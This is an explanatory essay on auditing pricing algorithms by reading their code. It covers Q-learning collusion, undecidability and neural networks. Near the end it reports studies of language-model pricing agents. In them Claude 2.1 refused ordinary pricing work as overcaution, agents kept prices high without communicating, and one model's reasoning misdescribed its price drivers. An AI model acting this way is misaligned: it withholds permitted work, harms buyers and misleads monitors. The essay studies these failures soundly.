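# Auditing pricing algorithms by inspecting their source code: what it costs, what it reveals and what it exposes

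## Why regulators would want to read a pricing algorithm's code

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends prices from data such as costs, demand and rivals' prices. Airlines, ride-hailing apps and online retailers use them, as do some hotels and petrol stations. According to the OECD background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a substantial minority of firms use software to track rivals' prices, but only a small share of those let the software change their own prices automatically. Regulators want to know whether pricing algorithms keep prices high, mislead buyers or treat some buyers worse than others, and one way to find out is to read the source code.

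A simple program's prices are easy to predict from its code. A bookseller's program might check the cheapest rival's price for the same title every hour and charge ten cents less, but never less than cost plus two dollars. If the book cost the seller $9.00 and the rival charges $15.00, the program sets a price of $14.90. If the rival drops to $10.50, the program sets a price of $11.00. This rule takes only a few lines of code, and anyone who reads them can work out the price for any cost and any rival price. Other programs estimate from past sales how demand responds to price, or try different prices and keep the ones that earn most. Within two months of being installed, such a program can be following a rule that nobody wrote.

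An auditor who asks for "the algorithm" may need several things. Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write. A neural network is a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Training data are the past prices, sales and other records it learned from. Logs record each price the program posted once the seller put it to use, the time, the information it used, and how much the seller then sold.

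### Why the law looks for an agreement

Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is higher than independent competition would produce. Charging such a price is generally legal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts read as requiring an agreement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the test in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (July 2026). A plaintiff must show something like a "meeting of minds" among the sellers. Circumstantial evidence will do, but similar prices alone are not enough, because sellers who each pursue their own interest may well arrive at similar prices. The plaintiff needs some further fact, such as evidence that a seller acted against its own interests.

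*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) traces this rule to a problem of evidence. Suppose one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows. The wholesale price of petrol may have risen for both. Or it may not have changed, and the second station was accepting the first's invitation to stop competing. The posted prices can be the same in either case. The difference lies in what each manager expected of the other, which a court cannot observe.

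In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer said that such pricing is undesirable, but that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Section 1, in Judge Richard Posner's words, "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". Courts have instead looked for communication between the sellers, which leaves traces. Harrington observes that plaintiffs who persuade a court that sellers did not act independently almost always have evidence of some overt act of communication.

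Software fits this scheme badly. Two sellers might each install a program that learns to set prices, neither knowing that the other has done so. After some months, both programs might settle on high prices without either manager knowing why. This is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices above competitive levels without any agreement between people. Because the managers exchanged no messages and did not foresee the high prices, they would not have broken Section 1 on Harrington's reading of the case law.

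### Harrington's proposal

To say what the law should forbid instead, Harrington needs a definition of collusion that does not depend on communication between firms. He defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from that outcome. The key element is the causal link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. High prices cannot define collusion, because a government price floor can also produce them.

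His own example has two firms that choose, period after period, between a low and a high price. If both choose low, each earns 2. If both choose high, each earns 4. If one undercuts the other, the cheaper firm earns 6 and the dearer one 1. In a single period each firm does better with the low price whatever the other does, so competition drives both down to 2. Now let both firms follow a harsher rule: charge the high price as long as everyone has always done so, and after any undercutting charge the low price for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to a firm of one unit of profit next period compared with one unit now. The two courses open to the firm are then worth:

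- Staying high: 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ)
- Undercutting once: 6 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting whenever δ, the weight a firm gives to future profit, is one half or more. A firm that cares enough about the future will therefore keep its price high out of self-interest, without anyone having to enforce it.

A programmer could write that rule in a line or two. It is harder to tell whether programs find such rules by themselves. Harrington summarises simulations in which Calvano and colleagues set two programs to play a two-price game of this kind. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each market situation. Both started out pricing competitively. Over 1,000 runs of a million periods each, competition emerged in 18.3% of runs and some form of collusive strategy in more than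 half. Learning to collude took 165,000 periods on average, or about 115 days if a period lasts a minute.

Other economists cited by the OECD argue that Q-learning programs reach collusion slowly and often fail to reach it. The evidence from real markets is thin. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, but did not change at stations with no competitor. They considered whether the software had failed to learn to compete or had learned not to compete. They concluded that such software can learn collusive strategies, but price data distinguish the two explanations only indirectly. As of 2023, the OECD's staff knew of no case against programs that had learned to collude unaided.

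Harrington's central point is that a pricing program's strategy, unlike one in a manager's head, is "in principle, observable", because the rule that turns circumstances into prices is in a file that someone can obtain. He places that rule in the code, though for a program that learns, it lies in the code and the learned numbers together. An authority could look for the scheme of reward and punishment itself, without needing to find a conversation.

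Harrington therefore proposes an outright ban on certain pricing algorithms, or on algorithms with certain properties. An authority would prove a violation either by examining the code or by feeding the program data and observing the prices it sets. In the two-firm example, the ban would cover any program whose price depends on the rival's past prices. Harrington says this would be far too crude for a real market, where it would also prohibit the bookseller's harmless undercutting rule. He also doubts that the Sherman Act could support such a ban, because the programs' owners have not agreed on anything. He looks instead to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition".

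Which properties should go on the list? Harrington suggests judging any candidate list by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(algorithm is on the banned list, given that it is collusive) / P(algorithm is on the banned list, given that it is competitive)

If a ban would catch 80 of every 100 collusive programs and 4 of every 100 competitive ones, the ratio is 20. If a wider ban would catch 95 of every 100 collusive programs and 38 of every 100 competitive ones, the ratio falls to 2.5. A high ratio is desirable, but Harrington does not advise making it as high as possible, because a very narrow ban might have a high ratio by catching almost no competitive programs while still missing most collusive ones.

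The proposal can work only if some list has a reasonably high ratio, which depends on whether the features that enable collusion differ from those that make pricing software useful. Harrington thinks they do. Legitimate programs estimate demand, find the best price for current conditions, adjust quickly when conditions change and tailor prices to customers, and none of this requires influencing what rivals will charge next.

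Harrington counts quick adjustment as an efficiency, which is doubtful because it can also keep prices high. The OECD cites work by Brown and MacKay in which pricing software softens competition without any collusion, because a seller who knows that a rival's program will match a price cut at once has little reason to cut. A ban aimed only at punishment would miss this effect. Harrington calls his sorting a first cut. He leaves the actual list to a research programme that would simulate markets, look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive, and rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden.

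### Ways of examining a program, and other things to look for

Harrington's two kinds of proof correspond to a standard division in software engineering. Static inspection means examining a program without running it, either by human reading or by automated analysis. Dynamic testing means running it on chosen inputs and recording what it does. To test for punishment, an auditor could hold costs and demand fixed, vary only the rival's recent prices, and see whether a price cut by the rival triggers a price war. Such tests cannot cover every input. Static inspection can be exact where it works. An auditor can write out a Q-learning program's whole pricing rule by finding the highest-valued price for each market situation in its table, although this is slow when the table is large. The source code alone does not contain the table, so the auditor needs that as well.

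An auditor may have black-box access, which shows only a program's inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also shows its code, weights and internal states. White-box access helps with dynamic testing too, because an auditor who knows the program's structure can choose more revealing test inputs.

Definitions of "white-box" access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for access to a model's weights and inner workings, and classes source code, documentation and training data as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), also on auditing AI systems, says a white-box auditor sees the source code but usually not the training data. The broader definition suits pricing better, since the code of a simple repricing program is its inner workings.

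Collusion is the hardest thing to look for because it arises between programs. Authorities also ask questions about a single firm's software, which the OECD considers easier to investigate. One is whether a ranking misleads users. Australia's consumer authority took the hotel comparison site Trivago to court over advertisements that promised users the best price, and the case depended on how the site's algorithm chose which offer to display most prominently. Another question is whether a seller charges people different prices based on what it knows about them. The OECD found little evidence of this in 2023, perhaps partly because firms that do it prefer not to disclose it. The US Federal Trade Commission has since pressed Delta, Uber, Target and about half a dozen other companies to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices, as Law360 reports in *FTC Probes Delta, Uber,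 Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

Auditors may also check whether a program uses rivals' confidential data. In the *Cornish-Adebiyi* case, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels sent current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a shared program called Rainmaker, which processed them along with competitors' figures and recommended room rates to each hotel. A lower court dismissed the complaint, but the Third Circuit revived it, holding that the allegations, if true, could support a finding of conspiracy. The Ninth Circuit had earlier reached the opposite result in a similar case. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, calls the alleged pooling of confidential data a significant factor in such cases. An auditor would therefore want to know which data enter the program and whose recommendations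 they affect, a narrower question than whether the program will collude.

### Three objections

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) take up Harrington's idea of looking inside the algorithm but object to doing so through the source code. They would rather apply a statistical test to data the program logs while it is in use.

One objection to inspecting source code is that it seems to require detailed scrutiny by experts, which is expensive. Another is that the inspection could leak the developers' intellectual property. Much of that property consists of trade secrets, which are valuable because they are secret and which their owners take reasonable steps to protect, so a leak could destroy the secrecy that made the code valuable.

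The remaining objection is that reading the code may be pointless. Hartline and colleagues write that the source code of popular "black box" methods, such as deep neural networks, gives little information about how the program will behave. Harrington had already accepted this for deep learning, and expected an authority to run such programs instead of reading them.

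## What reading the code can establish in theory

Code is most informative when a person wrote the whole pricing rule, as with the bookseller's program. Take a shop whose program matches the lowest rival but never goes below cost plus 5%. Its core is one line:

price = the larger of (lowest rival price) and (1.05 × cost)

If an item costs the shop $20, the floor is $21. This line shows that the program never sells below cost, never undercuts anyone, and doesn't take into account who the customer is. A long record of prices could only suggest these things.

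Reading the shop's code alone can't establish how high its price will be, because that also depends on its rivals' programs. Suppose the shop's code stays the same, it has one rival with the same costs, and both sellers start at $30. If the rival's program always goes a dollar below the shop, both prices fall to the $21 floor. If the rival runs the same matching line, both stay at $30 indefinitely, just as they would have stayed at $22 or $40 if they had started there. If the rival always charges 10% more than the shop, both prices rise without limit.

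Someone reading the code also cannot tell whether a price-matching rule is collusive. Matching may be an ordinary promise to customers that no competitor will be cheaper. But it can also hold prices up in Harrington's two-firm market, where he lists it, under its game-theory name "tit-for-tat", among the rules a program could use. A firm that undercuts a matching rival for one period gains 2 in that period, earning 6 instead of 4, but loses 3 in the next, earning 1 instead of 4 while it brings the price back up. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable for a firm that values next period's profit at more than two thirds of this period's.

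### A rule stored in a table

A Q-learning program's pricing rule is stored in its table of values, not in its source code. The table below shows invented values that such a program might hold after some months in Harrington's two-price market. Each value estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, that the program will earn if it charges the corresponding price now.

| Last period's prices (own, rival's) | Value of charging low | Value of charging high | Price the program charges |
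|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 20 | 19 | low |
| low, high | 20 | 19 | low |
| high, low | 20 | 19 | low |
| high, high | 24 | 40 | high |

To extract the rule, an auditor takes the larger value in each row. This program charges the high price only if both sellers did so last time. After any undercutting, it charges the low price from then on. This is the harsh rule from Harrington's example, and the bottom row shows why it works. Undercutting is worth only 24 because one period of high profit leads to a long run of low ones.

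Nothing in the source code reveals this. After each period the program changes a single cell of the table by a fixed formula:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how strongly new experience counts, and δ is again the weight on future profit. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.9. Suppose both prices were high, the program charges high again, and the rival cuts its price. The program earns 1 and moves to the "high, low" row, where the best value is 20. The 40 in the bottom row becomes 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (1 + 18), or 36.85. This is still more than 24, so the rule stays the same. If the same thing happened often enough, the value would drop below 24 and the program would charge the low price in every situation, with no change to its code.

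Before and after such a change, the source code amounts to the same instruction to maximise the seller's own profit. Whether an inspection would detect the change depends partly on what counts as source code. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) includes any formal representation of an algorithm, even a neural network's weights, so the table would presumably count too. The auditor also needs the table from the right date. Harrington warns that a program may price quite differently today from how it priced in the year that raised the suspicion.

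### Fifteen prices and 3,375 values

The two-price simulations that Harrington summarised were an early version of a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In that study, two sellers with equal costs chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller's program remembered only the two prices from the last period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It stored a value for each of the 15 possible prices in each situation, or 3,375 values in all.

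The programs began by setting prices at random and experimented less and less as time went on. A session ended when neither program's rule had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 periods to several million. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which experimentation faded. They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

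On this scale, 0% means full competition and 100% means full monopoly. Average gains were between 70% and 90% across the combinations, and 85% in the one the team studied most closely, where each seller earned roughly 44% more than it would have under competition. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, while the table grew to around 50,000 values and then to more than 750,000.

High profits alone would not have shown collusion, since badly designed programs can also overcharge by mistake. But the researchers had both tables, so they knew what each program would do in every situation, including those that never arose. They calculated whether either program could have earned more by following a different rule against its rival's final table. In about half of the sessions neither could have, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less than the most they could have.

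The team then forced one program to cut its price for a single period and followed both tables afterwards. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to around 1.54, and in most cases the punishment ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. Across all sessions, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

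These rules were easy to extract but hard to describe. The harsh rule of the toy table never appeared, because a single random experiment by either program would have trapped both at low prices. The punishments that appeared varied from session to session, and their average had no recognisable pattern. An auditor who searched the tables for a textbook form of collusion would have missed them. To find them, the auditor would have had to work out what each pair of tables leads to.

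Some settings in the source code narrow the possible causes of high prices. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and the threat of punishment does not affect programs that give no weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues simulated both kinds and found only small profit gains, not much larger than the coarse price list would produce by itself. A reader who finds either setting can discount the threat of punishment, but not every other cause.

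Checking whether a program uses rivals' past prices is a similar shortcut, but it can miss programs that keep prices high. In Harrington's two-price example, that test would be enough to identify the banned programs. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, reran the Calvano market with programs that had access only to their own past prices, and they still learned to keep prices high. A program that departed from the high price then punished itself, following a rule that ignored the rival's behavior. It is doubtful that this counts as collusion under Harrington's definition, because the other firm does not impose the punishment. Buyers still pay the high price, though.

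### Whether the programs really collude

The Calvano results have drawn sustained criticism. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the most detailed critique, analysing the algorithm in a version with two prices. In that version, the programs did not systematically learn collusive rules, and a substantial share of the high prices arose without a collusive pair of rules. The paper also showed that non-collusive rules can produce the same drop and gradual return in prices after a forced price cut. If the paper is right, this price pattern alone is weak evidence of collusion, which is a reason to look at the tables as well.

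The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in *Management Science* in June 2026, also concludes that Q-learning finds collusive rules only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. The Calvano programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, but their discount factor, δ, was 0.95, so a dollar earned 200 periods from now was worth less than a hundredth of a cent. For collusion to emerge, both sellers must also adopt the same program with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though a simple alternative earns more. According to the paper, sellers would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

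Calvano and colleagues had conceded that the timescale was an open problem. They pointed out that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulated markets before using them. This only partly answers the complaint, because the simulated market and rival have to resemble the real ones.

A separate exchange is more useful to someone who has to read code. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work den Boer and colleagues cite, studied programs that also calculate what their other prices would have earned, and update those values too. These programs learned faster and ended up at competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs which update only the value of the price they have just charged do learn genuinely collusive strategies, provided that they experiment at random. Both features,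 which values a program updates and how it experiments, are visible in a few lines of source code. Those lines therefore carry information about where prices may end up, but it took simulations to find out what they imply.

### Why one program's code cannot settle the question

An auditor who fully understands one seller's table still cannot tell from it whether customers are paying too much, because the price also depends on the rival's program and on past prices. Two sellers who both use the toy table above will charge the high price forever if both prices were high last period, and the low price forever if either was low. Against a rival that always charges the low price, the program does the same from the second period on.

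Calvano and colleagues observed the same dependence on a larger scale. They took programs that had finished learning with one partner, switched off the random experiments and gave each program a new partner. Each program kept its old table, yet the average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new partners then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original learning time, and the gain mostly recovered.

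Harrington compares this with the search for unfair discrimination. Whether an insurer's software takes a driver's gender into account depends only on that software, but a collusive pricing rule raises prices only when rivals' rules respond to it in the right way. This dependence on rivals also limits how far firms can police themselves. Gata (2019) observes in *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion* that a firm may know its own programs but not its competitors', so it cannot simulate very accurately how the programs will behave together.

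An authority that can demand every seller's table is in a better position. Given two tables that no longer change, it can start from any of the 225 situations, look up both programs' next prices, move to the resulting situation, and continue until a situation repeats. Calvano and colleagues did this for their sessions, and in 92% of them every starting point led back to the same long-run prices. A regulator would naturally want a tool that could do the same for any set of pricing programs it might receive.

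### Why no checker can work for every program

Gata, an economist at the Portuguese competition authority, argues that such a tool cannot exist. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

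Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

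The same difficulty applies to prices. A program could charge the competitive price every day while performing one more step of an unrelated calculation in the background. If the calculation finishes, and only then, the program switches to a collusive rule that punishes price cuts. A tool that could always tell whether a program will ever collude could therefore always tell whether a calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Watching the program for longer does not help, because the calculation might finish the day after the test ends.

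Gata's more formal version encodes the market data a learning program receives and the pricing rule it produces as whole numbers, so the program computes a function from numbers to numbers. Because some of these functions are on a list of banned algorithms and others are not, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always tell which kind a program computes. Several sellers' programs can be encoded together as a single number, so the result holds even for an authority that has the code of every firm in the market.

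Harrington's likelihood ratio measures how much more often a ban catches collusive programs than competitive ones. Gata also argues that if nobody can decide in general which programs are on the list, nobody can compute the two probabilities in this ratio or find the list with the highest ratio. This argument is weaker than the first result, because Harrington does not need the ratio for all conceivable programs, and an estimate from his simulated markets can be useful without being exact. Gata accepts that authorities may have to tolerate some errors, but objects that nobody has much idea how large they would be.

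### Checks that remain possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always finishes with the right answer for every program, but, as Gata says, it still allows a correct answer about a particular program.

It also applies to programs with unlimited memory, whereas a stored table's memory is finite. An auditor can inspect two frozen Q-learning tables completely, as the 225 situations showed. A program that is still learning is also finite, but if each of its 3,375 values takes up 64 bits, it could hold any of 2 to the power of 216,000 different tables. No computer could check them all, so an authority that wants certainty has to freeze the table first.

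Another way around the theorem is to restrict what sellers may write. A regulator could require pricing rules to have a small, fixed number of internal states and no open-ended calculations, then check each one exhaustively. Sellers could still collude using such rules. Gata notes that the matching rule needs only two states, as does the rule that punishes a price cut for ever. For every number n, there is also a rule that punishes for n periods, so a list of forbidden rules would never be complete and the ban would have to describe a property instead.

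Hartline and colleagues describe a way to shift the work to the seller. The regulator writes a specification in formal logic that excludes the features of collusion, each seller submits a proof that its program meets the specification, and the regulator prohibits any program without one. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically, so the theorem doesn't rule out this approach, although some harmless programs will fail because nobody can find a proof for them. Kroll and colleagues had already discussed in 2017 what undecidability means for the legal oversight of software in general. For pricing, the harder problem is writing the specification, because it would have to distinguish a punishment from an ordinary response to competition, and the one-line matching rule can be either.

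Mathematicians can also prove results about a whole family of learning programs. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) shows that the rules certain interacting programs learn in the long run correspond to the stable points of an equation that can be analysed. For a market where firms choose quantities, Possnig gives the exact conditions under which the programs will not learn the competitive outcome. Those conditions concern the information the programs base their decisions on, which an auditor could look up in the code. Such results are still rare. According to *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024), no algorithm that researchers had shown to collude came with a guarantee that its learning would settle down. The paper summarises a method for calculating how likely collusion is with one algorithm that has such a guarantee, and applies it to two simple markets.

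All of these checks work best on programs that sellers have little reason to use. Q-learning is readable because it stores a separate value for each price in each situation, but this also makes it slow. Faster methods adjust many related values at once, often with a neural network, and Calvano and colleagues admit that these methods resemble black boxes. Courthoud adds that most reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in practice already uses such networks instead of a table. Harrington thinks static testing may be feasible for Q-learning, but concedes that in practice it is "unlikely to be an effective method".

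## Why a neural network's code says little about its prices

A Q-learning table needs a separate row for every market situation, so it soon grows too large to fill. If a program used 20 figures with 15 possible values each, its table would need more than 300,000 billion billion rows. A neural network replaces the rows with a formula that gives a price for any situation, even one that never came up in training, so the auditor has no rows to look up.

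### A network with 6,479 weights

A small pricing network might have 20 inputs, such as the item's cost, the stock left, the day of the week and both sellers' recent prices. These feed into two "hidden" layers of 64 units each, followed by 15 outputs, one for each price the seller might charge. Every hidden unit and every output has one weight for each number it receives, plus a constant, which also counts as a weight because the network learns it in the same way.

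| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 64 × (20 + 1) | 1,344 |
| Second hidden layer | 64 × (64 + 1) | 4,160 |
| Outputs | 15 × (64 + 1) | 975 |
| Total | | 6,479 |

To set a price, the program collects the 20 current figures. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every figure by its weight for that figure, then adds up the results and its constant. The unit passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is negative. The second layer does the same with the 64 numbers it receives from the first. Each output then combines the second layer's 64 numbers into a score in the same way, but keeps negative totals. The program charges the price with the highest score. The whole calculation takes 6,336 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

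The code for it is four lines long. Here A, B and C stand for the blocks of weights, and a, b and c for the constants:

- first = the larger of 0 and (A × inputs + a)
- second = the larger of 0 and (B × first + b)
- scores = C × second + c
- price = the price with the highest score

These lines are identical in a program that competes and in one that colludes. Suppose, for simplicity, that one unit in the second layer outputs the size of the rival's latest price cut in dollars, or zero if there was no cut. The score for charging $18 is 5, and the score for charging $15 is 4 plus the unit's output times a weight. If that weight is 0, the rival's price cuts have no effect and the program stays at $18. If it is 2, a one-dollar cut raises the score for $15 to 6, and the program drops its price. Changing one weight out of 6,479 is enough to change how the program responds to its rival. In a real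 network the response would be harder to find, because training usually spreads it over many units, each of which also affects how the price responds to cost, stock and other inputs.

Harrington writes that the link between a neural network's code and the basis for its choices is "too complex to sort out". The OECD adds that deep learning, which uses networks of several layers, forms its own combinations of the inputs. An analyst doesn't have to choose those combinations, but it is hard to tell afterwards which inputs mattered and how much.

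Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate the exact price for any 20 input figures, as often as they like. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, an article on European competition law, therefore goes too far in claiming that the opacity of deep learning makes it impossible to know whether a high price comes from lawful parallel conduct or from collusion between programs. The weights do not, however, provide a short description of the pricing that holds in every situation.

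### What the code around the network shows

Most of a pricing system's code surrounds the network. It gathers the inputs, trains the weights and processes the price the network produces. People wrote this code, and an auditor can read it like any other software. The examples below are invented.

| What the code shows | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The program loads a rival's unpublished occupancy figures | Did competitors pool confidential data? |
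| Objective | Training rewards the seller's profit plus half the rival's | Did someone intend to soften competition? |
| Constraints | The price may never go below a named rival's | Is the software carrying out an agreement? |
| Update schedule | The network retrains every night on the last 90 days | Which weights set the price on a given date? |
| Overrides | A manager can fix prices by hand during holidays | Did a person or the network set this price? |

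Such lines of code matter most when a legal case depends on what people agreed or intended. Brambilla describes a British case in which two sellers of posters on Amazon used pricing software to keep to prices they had already agreed. In the European *Eturas* case, a travel booking platform capped the discounts that agencies could offer, partly through technical restrictions in its software. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agencies could be presumed to know of the cap, and so could be liable. A cap or a rule against undercutting is easy to see in the code, and it is equally good evidence whether or not the software also contains a neural network.

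Reading the source code reveals almost nothing about collusion that programs learn by themselves, since the stated objective is just the seller's own profit. European law, like American law, requires more than high prices to establish illegal collusion. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices". Brambilla found no decision by an EU or national authority against sellers whose programs had learned to collude without human involvement.

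The code only partly answers questions about discrimination. A list of inputs shows whether the program receives a customer's race or gender directly. But Harrington points out that removing race from the data may not be enough, because a program can infer it from where people live, what they earn and how long they studied. Similarly, a network that never receives rivals' prices can still respond when a rival undercuts the seller, because it receives the seller's own sales, which drop. An input's presence also doesn't prove that it has any influence, since the weights attached to it may be close to zero.

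### When the source code is a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that has been trained on enormous amounts of text and produces text in response to text. A seller can use one to set prices by sending the company that runs it the latest sales figures and a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary English. The seller's source code may then consist of a page of English and a line that calls another company's model. The seller cannot hand over the model's weights because it does not have them.

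Firms have begun to use such models for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters of generative AI pricing tools. It also quotes Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

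Fish and colleagues put two language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each period, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents could not exchange messages, and nothing in the prompt revealed that the rival was also a program. Each run lasted 300 periods, whereas Q-learning had needed hundreds of thousands.

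The team first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "manipulate prices". The team then gave GPT-4 two versions of the instructions for the two-seller market, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they repeated this priority and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged exploration, "including possibly risky or aggressive options", and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

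Both versions led to prices above the competitive level across 21 runs each. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 in the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The extra fact in the second version does not explain the gap, because when the researchers asked new agents with each version whether undercutting sells more, all 20 answers for each version were yes.

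An auditor who read these prompts would find two unremarkable business instructions. Economic theory would not have helped much either. At Harrington's suggestion, the team added a sentence to the second version saying that profit now is always better than profit later. This should weaken collusion, by the logic of his two-firm example. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, practically unchanged from 1.689, and price wars were 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' notes. The team speculates that the sentence drew attention to the future, although it was meant to play the future down.

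The team found the effect again in February 2026, when it repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The price averaged 1.79, and profits were a little over 40% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The researchers acknowledge that the market is simple and the horizon fixed, but the long training that made Q-learning implausible as a commercial tool is no longer an obstacle.

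### What the agents write about their prices

Unlike the small pricing network, language models give an auditor written reasoning to examine. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, which they put at about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the notes may also have affected prices, but it cannot easily explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions.

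The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, agents given the first version of the instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and those given the second charged about a fifth of a cent less. Calvano's programs retaliated far more sharply. The estimates for the agents also come from prices they happened to charge, so they reveal little about how an agent would respond to a deep, sudden cut.

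Asking the model directly is no substitute for this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the reply was that it would not and that cartels are illegal in many places, which might have satisfied a careful merchant.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether an agent's written reasoning reveals collusion. They ran nine models in markets with two and three sellers. In the two-seller market, they used a separate language model to list the causes and effects that each agent cited in its reasoning, and statistical tests to find which past figures predicted its prices. With three sellers, they compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices predicted its own. GPT-5's reasoning was the most accurate in this three-seller comparison, yet GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive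 model's reasoning stated an intent to cooperate but misdescribed what drove its prices.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. It still has some value, since a reader could have caught the model in their study that stated its intent. GPT-5 is a harder case for monitoring, because an agent can correctly describe which rivals it responds to while its customers still pay too much.

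Some lines in a prompt do have large and predictable effects. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper, reports that identical agents that valued future profit kept prices high, and that differences between agents weakened the effect. It also reports that a plain instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, pushed prices below the competitive level and nearly down to cost. This suggests a simple remedy, though it leaves sellers with almost no margin and few would adopt it voluntarily. Because this instruction worked and the one about future profit failed, an auditor has to run a prompt to learn what a sentence in it does.

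High prices are only one outcome to look for. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate earlier work in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market by concentrating on different products, without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues report that when the company Andon Labs gave models other ways to communicate, the models used them to collude.

### Explaining a network's prices

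If a network produces no text, an auditor can use software meant to explain its output. One such tool is a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average price changes as one input changes. To make one, the auditor might take 100 situations from the seller's records, set the rival's price to $20 in all of them, run the network on each and average the resulting prices, then repeat this for $19, $18 and so on.

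The average can hide the pattern the auditor is looking for. Suppose that in 90 of 100 situations the network does not change its price when the rival cuts its own by 10%. In the other 10, where both sellers had charged high prices for a month, the network responds to the same cut by lowering its price by 20%. The plot shows an average drop of roughly 2%, which looks like mild competition. Drawing a separate curve for each situation would reveal the difference, if the records include enough situations that follow a month of high prices.

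Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a single price among the inputs. The method starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time in every possible order, and assigns each input its average effect on the price.

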